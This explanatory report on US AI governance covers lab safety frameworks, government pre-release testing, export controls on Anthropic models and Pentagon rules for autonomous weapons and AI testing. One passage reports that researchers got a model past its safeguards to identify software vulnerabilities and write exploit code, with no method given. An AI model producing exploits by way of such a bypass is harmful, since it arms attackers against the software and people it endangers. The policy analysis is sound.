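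On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump, promising more than the law requires. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. An external auditor would fill the largest gap in SB 53, but the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

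A lab can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. Under SB 53 a large developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but nobody has to approve it. The law seems to let a company loosen a threshold, release a model under the new version and explain itself a few weeks later. Competition is one reason a lab might do this. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. (Labs' rules on military use are separate from these frameworks, and have also changed.)

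### National security testing before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The White House responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the Defense Department's National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

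The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days, although some summaries describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order says it does not create any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model could pass them and still be unreliable or biased.

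Ten days later the government showed that it had other means. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account. On June 9 the company released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners in cyber defense. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

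On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic argues that the danger was small. It found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reports that this blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. However, the classifier also flags more harmless requests in routine coding. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation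 (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

A senior administration official instead blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not address that complaint, which is about the company's conduct more than the model's abilities. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Egan, who has served as a legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented".

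The Commerce Department restored some trusted partners' access to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to security commitments. Anthropic has promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help with testing. It will also tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards and set aside computing power for government research.

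OpenAI was also affected. On June 26 it limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and about two weeks later it got the go-ahead for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The center often criticizes the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from another think tank, FAI, reached much the same conclusion in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (GovConWire) helps their case.

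No statute makes a lab wait for approval, and no court has had to decide whether export controls can be used to impose that wait for a model on general sale. "Licensing" therefore overstates the law, though it fairly describes the pressure on frontier labs, which can hardly treat a request from Washington as optional after June. A licensing law would also normally set the standard companies must meet. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and in October Conner still could not tell which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

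The most capable commercial models therefore now face a kind of review once used for defense, with classified tests and a decision by an intelligence agency. Anthropic's product became stricter as a result. The disputed OpenAI contract document contained the opposite request, for "minimal refusal rates", but that request concerned national security staff, while the one to Anthropic concerned the public.

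### What a buyer can demand beyond the law

A private buyer with enough bargaining power can ask for much of what M-25-22 requires federal agencies to put in their contracts. For instance, a bank buying a model to review loan applications could insist on testing the model on the bank's own past cases and on being notified before a new version replaces the one it tested.

The events of 2026 suggest further contract terms. A buyer that wants to know about incidents has to write that into the contract, because SB 53 does not require the lab to tell its customers, and the incident reports it sends to a state office are exempt from California's public records law. The buyer should probably also ask for notice of changes to the filters as well as the model. Anthropic's new classifier made Fable 5 less convenient for ordinary programmers, and a buyer that had tested only the earlier setup would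 have had out-of-date results.

Buyers also need a plan for losing the model altogether. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that government review could delay businesses' access to new capabilities. The June shutdown was worse than a delay because it immediately took away a model that customers were already using. A contract cannot override an export control, but it can give the customer a refund or a tested substitute.

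If the vendor signed the September accord, the buyer can ask to see the external auditor's findings. Small customers usually accept a lab's standard terms online and will rarely get these findings. Even a large bank is unlikely to see the model's results on the government's classified benchmarks.

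## What defense policy requires before AI is fielded

A missile that picks its own targets is a national security system, so the civilian practices for high-impact AI do not apply to it. The rules for such weapons are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that it does not ban them, although news reports often suggest that it does.

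The conditions apply however the department buys the weapon, because the directive defines "fielding" as making a weapon available for operational use under any acquisition approach, including prototyping. A drone bought through an other transaction agreement must therefore meet them, even though many contract clauses do not apply to such agreements.

### Three classes of weapon

The directive classifies weapons mainly by what the operator does, and hardly at all by how advanced the software is.

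A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software can still find and track possible targets, rank them, determine when to fire and steer the missile in its last seconds. Many "fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous weapons.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human input. If the weapon is operator-supervised, a person does not have to approve each attack but can stop the weapon before it causes unacceptable damage.

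The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, so a drone that an operator sends to destroy one column of tanks on one road is semi-autonomous. A model of tank does not count, so a drone told to destroy any tank of that model in the valley is autonomous, even though the two drones might run nearly the same code.

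### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Designers of all three classes of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

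Human judgment means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. Suppose an officer checks that an area contains no civilians and then sends an autonomous drone to search it for an hour. That could plausibly meet the standard, even though nobody sees the target before the drone strikes.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the term loose, because requiring a person to approve every target would rule out some defenses against missile salvos, which leave no time for approval. But a loose term also makes it hard for anyone outside the department to show that a weapon doesn't meet it.

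Other parts of the directive are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator takes and which the system takes. The military services must certify that operators have been trained, and must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Lawyers must review every weapon for consistency with the law of war.

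### The two senior reviews

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

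They have to verify the following points:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | The services have demonstrated it with the actual controls, training and doctrine |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or stops or asks; the plan for using it accounts for risks to non-targets | Not listed separately |
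| Failures | The design minimizes their likelihood and consequences | Protections are in place, and staff monitor changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that staff can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behavior |
| Training and controls | Not listed separately | Operators have adequate training and can readily understand the controls |
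| AI ethical principles | Plans are in place to follow them | The weapon's use of AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Reviewers mostly examine designs and plans at the first review and ask for evidence at the second. The first review may still come fairly late, because programs outside the largest category begin formal development only after a preliminary design review. A company could well have a working prototype by then.

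Neither review has a numerical pass mark. Testing must meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of hitting the wrong target or losing control of the weapon to someone else. Minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none and is no more exact than M-25-21 on this point.

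The directive requires a more demanding approval process than the OMB rules do for any civilian AI tool, and it is much stricter about who accepts the risk. M-25-21 leaves that decision to lower-level officials, while the directive assigns it to three officials near the top of the department, any one of whom can block a weapon. They also review the weapon's design before the department commits to developing it, whereas M-25-21 mainly governs what happens before use.

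An approved weapon needs both reviews again if a change takes it outside what the officials approved, such as a change to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. Routine retraining on new images would presumably not require new reviews, though testers would still have to check that critical safety features still worked. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

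Some experts thought the 2023 revision helped weapons developers. It added a flowchart and a working group that advises on whether a weapon needs review, without imposing major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told the outlet that the revision was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers". The text supports this view, because a manager who knows what three officials want to see can prepare for it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through review, so it is unclear whether many managers have done this.

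### Which weapons are exempt

Four groups of weapons need testing and legal review but no senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which would presumably include some jammers

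The last three exemptions cover only attacks on materiel (equipment), not people. They can apply to a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches, but not to an autonomous drone that hunts for soldiers.

Exempting some weapons is sensible, but the exemptions depend on how the department intends to use a weapon, and the same gun could defend a base one day and support an attack the next. Commanders must therefore get specific approval before they use an exempt weapon in a way the exemptions do not cover. The department's purchasing guidance is also supposed to require a written record of why a weapon is exempt. But the three senior officials do not have to confirm that judgment, and the working group advises only when a service asks.

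Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines or anything that is not a weapon system. An AI agent that hacks a power grid and shuts it down would need no approval under the directive, even if it did more harm than an armed drone.

### Software that recommends targets

Suppose a program combines satellite images, intercepted calls and drone video, and lists 200 buildings that an enemy may be using. An officer chooses buildings from the list, and aircraft bomb them.

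The program probably falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon system. Even if the department treated it as part of one, the officer's choice would normally make the system semi-autonomous. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly allows software to point out and rank possible targets, as long as an operator decides which to attack. The program would then have to meet the general testing and design requirements but would not need the senior reviews.

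The classification does not depend on how carefully the officer chooses. An officer who approves each building in five seconds because the program is usually right has still selected the target. The civilian definition of high-impact AI would cover this program more easily, because it depends on how much the AI's output counts in the decision, while the directive's classification depends on who makes the final selection. This is probably the largest gap in the defense rules, since such software can influence far more strikes than a single model of drone.

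CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a think tank paper written after the White House ordered a new version of the directive, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions. The CSIS proposal would close the gap, but it would need a threshold for which software requires review. Without one, three busy department officials could end up reviewing every mapping tool that air planners use.

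NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* connects the debate to the department's use of AI-powered systems in large operations in Venezuela and Iran. The outlet also reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. That description is fair for planning software at a headquarters but too broad for AI inside a weapon, which testers must show to be robust and quick to reprogram on new data.

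### AI that is not a weapon

For years the department's main policy on AI of every kind was a set of five ethical principles, which the defense secretary adopted in February 2020. Directive 3000.09 reproduces them:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and its data sources and methods are open to audit.
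- Reliable: each AI capability has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: staff can detect unintended consequences and can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.

The principles cover much of the same ground as M-25-21, but they do not set out steps for a program manager to follow, such as getting a particular official's approval or writing a particular document. Nearly three years after the principles were adopted, the directive still required two offices to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for putting them into practice.

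In October 2024, President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25) added more specific rules. A companion framework divided AI uses by risk. It prohibited some, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or removing human involvement from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It allowed high-impact uses if agencies followed minimum practices, including risk assessment and testing. The framework was the closest national security counterpart to the civilian system, and it covered software that Directive 3000.09 does not.

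In the 2020 principles, responsibility concerned how the department's staff develop and control AI. In an AI strategy memo on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" around the models themselves, which should answer objectively, without ideological "tuning", and come without vendor restrictions on lawful military uses. He also told the department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reads the order as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

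The new definition does not fit easily with the directive. A model could be objective and free of vendor limits yet fail in fog. The 2023 text also still has senior officials check autonomous weapons against the five principles.

### What replaced NSM-25

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework and its list of prohibited uses.

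Under "adoption", agencies are to find missions where AI can help, remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Under "adaptation", they should use commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers. They can customize it or build their own if security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

"Assurance" requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, to operate within the law, and to be tested. Agencies must also ensure that no vendor can disable or alter a system they depend on without government approval. "Accountability" forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting these obligations.

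The memorandum defines the four technical terms in the assurance pillar. An example, such as a model that labels vehicles in drone video, makes them easier to follow.

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The model labels trucks correctly in the desert footage it was bought for.
- Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. The model still works in snow.
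- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. Staff can make the model look for missile launchers first.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when needed. Staff notice that it has begun to label buses as launchers, and they fix it or take it out of service.

Robustness is hard to achieve because image models often do much worse on scenes unlike their training data. But all four terms describe how well the system serves its user. A highly steerable model would pursue an unlawful objective as readily as a lawful one, so the law and the people who set the objectives have to protect everyone else.

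The 2020 principle on bias has no close equivalent either. NSPM-11 forbids ideological bias, which is different from a face recognition model making more mistakes on dark-skinned people. A reliability test might reveal those mistakes if the testers report results separately for each group.

NSPM-11 contains no counterpart to the civilian impact assessment and requires no particular test scores. It leaves most of the detail to later documents. Three were due within 90 days, by September 3, 2026: an updated Directive 3000.09, a policy on AI in national security systems, and a classified annex. A risk management strategy and standard testing methods were due a month later.

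### The two documents due in September

The policy on national security systems could matter more than the new directive. NSPM-11 assigned the policy to OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for these systems. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the committee can also order an agency to act against a threat to one of these systems. The policy is supposed to "maximize consistency" with civilian rules such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate".

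If the drafters adopted the civilian definition of high-impact AI, the program that lists 200 buildings would probably need an impact assessment, testing before use and continued monitoring. But the phrase "to the extent appropriate" would also let them leave targeting out.

As of early December 2026, neither the new Directive 3000.09 nor this policy seems to have become public, though either may exist unpublished. The law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so a few members of Congress could know of a revision that hasn't been made public. The department cleared the 2023 version for public release, and keeping its successor secret would be a step backward in transparency.

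For now, the 2023 text is the best available guide to how the department reviews autonomous weapons. The rules for other AI are less clear. NSPM-11 requires agencies to update their policies after the new guidance comes out, so some internal rules written under NSM-25 may still be in use, although that memorandum is no longer in force.

The department is preparing to field many more autonomous systems. On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for initial operations to begin. The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed weapons and other systems. Its staff will need to know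 early which of these systems require senior approval.

### Whether the changes weaken the rules

Observers disagree about whether NSPM-11 makes AI policy more or less cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the administration becoming more careful and cites the memorandum's language on testing and surveillance. They use different baselines. NSPM-11 is looser than NSM-25, which it replaced, but it emphasizes testing and limits more than the administration's 2025 AI policies, which concentrated on removing regulation.

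The administration argues that earlier rules imposed "undue bureaucracy", slowed the military's access to good technology and left it dependent on single vendors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to give soldiers and intelligence staff the most advanced and reliable AI while ensuring responsible use. Delay does cause harm. If a better model would identify vehicles more accurately, analysts make avoidable mistakes every month that paperwork holds it up.

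The government has made a similar case for autonomous weapons. It argued in a 2018 paper, summarized by the Congressional Research Service, that automated target identification can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. This is plausible for some weapons, but it has to be shown for each one, which is a reason to keep strict testing.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argues that NSPM-11 removes guardrails and accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memorandum's surveillance clause supports this criticism. The clause adds little because unlawful surveillance was already prohibited, whereas a list of prohibited uses can rule out things that the law allows or leaves unclear. The memorandum's defenders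 can reply that the missing detail belongs in the follow-up policy, but that reply is weak until someone can read the policy.

Human Rights Watch also objects to the older standard. It campaigns for a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force, so it considers "appropriate levels of human judgment" too permissive. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Their concerns include accidents, accountability, and whether such weapons can distinguish civilians from fighters. The US government does not support a ban.

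Senator Ruben Gallego raised a narrower concern in a letter to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11, warning that a rapid rewrite of Directive 3000.09 could put American troops and allies at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would reduce that risk if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Supporters of autonomous weapons can share this concern, since a drone that misidentifies its targets can also kill the soldiers who launched it.

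### Congress and the 2027 defense bill

The department can revise Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill, finished on June 10, would change that by putting the review process into law. Liang reports that the text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

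The Senate text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to supply enough data for monitoring and keep records of how it selected targets. After a bad strike, those records would help investigators determine whether the software or the officer made the mistake.

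The committee would also

- set criteria for testing and evaluation,
- create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and
- ban the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The nuclear ban would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would do much of the testing, but the department had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The committee still urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

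The House Armed Services Committee's version, approved on June 5, is shorter and leaves more to the department. It directs the department to update its policy on autonomous systems and military AI and to consider many of the same issues, without specifying how the policy must resolve them.

By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still weighing the defense bill's contents in early December. If the House's approach prevails, the department will continue to write the standard its own weapons must meet.

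## How AI is tested in defense acquisition

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons but leaves most of the method to other documents. Those documents also cover AI that needs no senior review, such as a model that labels vehicles in drone video for analysts at an Army headquarters. Engineers test such a model while building it, soldiers then try it in realistic conditions, and staff are supposed to keep checking it once it is in use.

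### Developmental testing

In developmental testing, the program office and the contractor check whether a system meets its specification, and look for faults while they are still cheap to fix. For the vehicle model, engineers might measure accuracy separately for each vehicle type, camera height and kind of weather.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that act with little or no human involvement. These systems need extra work during developmental testing because a human operator makes up for many software faults by noticing that something looks wrong. When there is no operator, engineers have to test how the software itself responds to unexpected situations.

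The department's AI office, the CDAO, publishes guidance on testing all kinds of AI. Lugo and Davis assessed how useful it is by following two hypothetical programs, an AI targeting tool and an ordinary flight planner, through the planning steps for defense software. Of the five concerns on which they judged the available guidance, only testing had explicit support for the targeting tool, largely because of the CDAO. Its guidance explains how to set performance criteria for a system whose outputs vary and how to map the conditions in which the system works.

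The department's core instructions on buying and testing software lack this detail. A program office that overlooks the CDAO guidance could therefore write tests that suit a flight planner, with one correct output for each input. The vehicle model might pass such a test on 50 daytime clips and still fail at dusk. (Only one of the two authors, who has worked in defense acquisition, made these judgments, so another expert might score the guidance differently.)

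### Operational testing

Operational testing checks whether typical users can do their jobs with the system in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the procedures for AI, and much of it concerns data. Developers use one dataset to train the model and another to tune it. They share a third with the testers so that both sides measure performance the same way.

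The testers keep a fourth dataset to themselves. It must share no items with the other three, represent real operations, and include cases unlike the training data. For the vehicle model, it might contain a truck under camouflage netting or a burned-out bus. Under Memorandum M-25-22, civilian agencies should also keep their test data from the vendor, but the manual is more specific about what the data should contain.

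The manual allows testers to examine the model by itself but requires them to test it inside the complete system. Testing the complete system is the right priority because a good model can still perform badly in the field. For instance, engineers may have to compress the model to fit on a small onboard computer, and the manual tells testers to consider how that affects its behavior.

Testers also have to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, understand its decisions, and react in time when it does something unexpected. If the vehicle model is right 97 times out of 100, a tester would want to know whether analysts catch the three errors or have stopped looking for them.

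Testers must simulate attacks on the AI, including attempts to corrupt its data, fool it with misleading inputs and extract information from it. They also assess the system against the department's five ethical principles.

This testing requires a lot of access to the vendor's work. Testing organizations are supposed to help write contract terms that give them the training data, the model's architecture and weights, and the training methods. OMB's guidance on ideological bias, by contrast, advises civilian agencies to avoid demanding a language model's weights where practicable. A small contractor that built the vehicle model for the Army might well agree to the defense terms, but a frontier lab probably would not, since its weights are among its most valuable secrets.

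The manual does not cover the labs' models. Its December 2024 text focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The department promised to update it once test procedures for those types mature. The general rules on operational testing in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) still apply to language models, but these models lack the detailed procedures that exist for the vehicle labeler. The exclusion was understandable in 2024 but became a serious gap in 2025, when the department made its agreements with four frontier labs.

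### Monitoring after fielding

The manual requires timely detection of data drift, which occurs when incoming data no longer resemble the data used to build and test the model. Testers must also support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a way to restore an earlier version. The program manager must decide in advance what will trigger retesting.

Lugo and Davis found that the guidance for software programs only partly specifies how to detect drift, when to retrain a model and how much decline is too much. Their list of the main governing documents omits the operational testing manual, so the gap may be smaller than they suggest. But the manual lets each program choose its own trigger, so a manager under pressure to keep a tool running could choose a lenient one.

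They also found no clear requirement to record which data, model weights and settings went into each release. Without those records, investigators of a bad strike might not be able to tell whether the cause was a software flaw, poisoned data or a compromised model.

### How a lab's evaluation differs

Before releasing a model, a frontier lab evaluates it across many possible uses, with much of the testing aimed at dangerous capabilities. An operational test covers one system, with its users, on a particular mission. Each can miss what the other finds. A lab might show that its model gives novices no real help with biological weapons, but the model could still garble place names when it summarizes intercepted radio calls. A test of those summaries would probably not reveal that the model is good at hacking.

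The department can reuse some of the lab's work, such as its results on how easily users get around the safeguards. It still has to test the model on each important mission, which becomes expensive when one model serves dozens of them. The problem is worse for a general chatbot, because operational testing depends on a defined job. If any soldier can ask the chatbot anything, testers have to guess which jobs people will give it.

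### The office that checks the tests

The military services run most tests themselves, and the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees them. According to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, Congress created this office in 1983 after failures that included deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle. The director assesses weapons independently of the services. Programs on the office's oversight list also need the director's approval to depart from the AI testing manual.

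In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's testing-oversight office by about half. The office had 94 employees, 82 civilians and 12 in uniform, and the order left 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader (The Washington Times, 2025). He also ordered contractor support to end within seven days, though leaders could ask to keep contractors they considered necessary. Hegseth argued that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might lower the quality of the office's second opinions but might not affect safety (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025).

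A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programs. By POGO's count, recent cuts had also removed 99 programs from the office's oversight list. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

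Programs on the "middle tier" pathway, which skips some acquisition steps to field equipment sooner, receive the least oversight. In February 2026 the oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such programs, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand this work, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The services may well have tested the other 95 or so, but without this office's review. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require some form of oversight for them.

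GAO's audit covered weapons in general and does not show how many of the programs that lost oversight use AI. A shortage of expertise is likely to hurt AI testing in particular, because a reviewer who has spent a career on artillery may not notice a badly chosen test dataset.

Testing is also a problem in AI purchases more broadly. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Defense Department and three civilian agencies. Officials at these agencies and at the Commerce Department described their main difficulties in buying AI, which GAO lists as including "early testing and continuous evaluation." In a separate review of weapons testing policy, GAO made 13 recommendations, including that testers help shape acquisition strategies and that users give feedback throughout. The Defense Department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

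### New models within 30 days

Hegseth's January AI strategy memo, issued under the department's secondary name, Department of War (2026), requires the CDAO to arrange deliveries with AI vendors so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. That is much shorter than the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available in its cloud for top secret work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

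There is a good argument for moving faster than that. By the time staff with top secret clearance got GPT-4, the public had had better models for months, and an outdated model makes mistakes that a newer one would avoid. In his memo, Hegseth goes further and tells the department to treat delay as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not always behave as intended. He applies this principle both to chatbots that draft routine emails, where it may be true, and to models that help choose targets, where it is much harder to defend.

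The 30-day aim leaves little time for operational testing. If a lab releases a model on March 1, staff have until March 31 to install it on government networks, get a security authorization, run the tests and deal with any problems they find. Computers can run thousands of test questions overnight, and the testing manual calls for as much automation as possible. But a trial with soldiers takes people, equipment and often a test range booked in advance. If a lab releases a new model every three months, a newer model will always be out before a four-month trial ends.

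The department could ease the strain in several ways:

- Testers could start before the public release if the lab gives them early access, as labs already can under the June executive order on cyber capabilities.
- Staff could release a new model for office work first, and keep the previous version on riskier missions until the tests are done.
- Testers could concentrate on what has changed, and rerun the tests that the old version passed.

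The memo requires none of these. It lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The CDAO reports monthly on how quickly it deploys AI for the strategy's seven leading projects. The memo also makes the 30-day schedule and "model objectivity" each a "primary procurement criterion" for models, but neither measures how well a model does a military job.

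Despite this aim, M-25-21 still requires testing for high-impact uses outside national security systems, however recently the lab released the model. The department's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, is meant for three million military and civilian staff, so some of them will probably find high-impact uses for it before anyone has tested it for those uses.

### The assessment framework Congress ordered

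Congress has ordered a common method for assessing the department's AI, on a much slower schedule. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defense law, requires a team led by the CDAO to write a standard framework for evaluating AI models. It must include

- performance standards and testing procedures,
- documentation of how developers built the model,
- security requirements,
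- compliance with ethical principles, and
- time periods for validating a model.

The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. This could fill the gap that the testing manual leaves for language models, since the law covers AI models in general.

The team was due by June 1, 2026, and the framework is due a year later. The department then has until January 1, 2028 to assess all its "major" AI systems. If the department meets the 30-day aim, it could deploy several generations of models before the framework exists. The framework must include a way for the department to rely on other agencies' assessments, so it would not always need to repeat a test by the Commerce Department.

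To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year, be in operational use, and be connected to an important information system. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that some of the most powerful systems, in highly consequential roles, might have only a few users. A targeting program used by 60 trained analysts would not need the mandatory assessment, but a popular travel-booking tool might. A threshold based on possible harm would make more sense, although harm is harder to estimate than the number of users.

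Basumallik and colleagues also note that Congress set no performance thresholds and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. They have some sympathy for this, because numbers in a statute can go out of date and are hard to change. The defense committees should get a briefing within 30 days of each milestone, where they can ask what standards the team has chosen.

The same law covers intelligence agencies separately. It directs them to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI, as Lawfare reports.

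### The test methods NSPM-11 ordered

President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, set a much earlier deadline for standard test methods. It gave the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit them. The methods must cover how to verify that a high-security AI system meets requirements and how to keep it working over time. Two White House officials review the methods, which are published only "where appropriate", so the department could have met the deadline without the public seeing anything.

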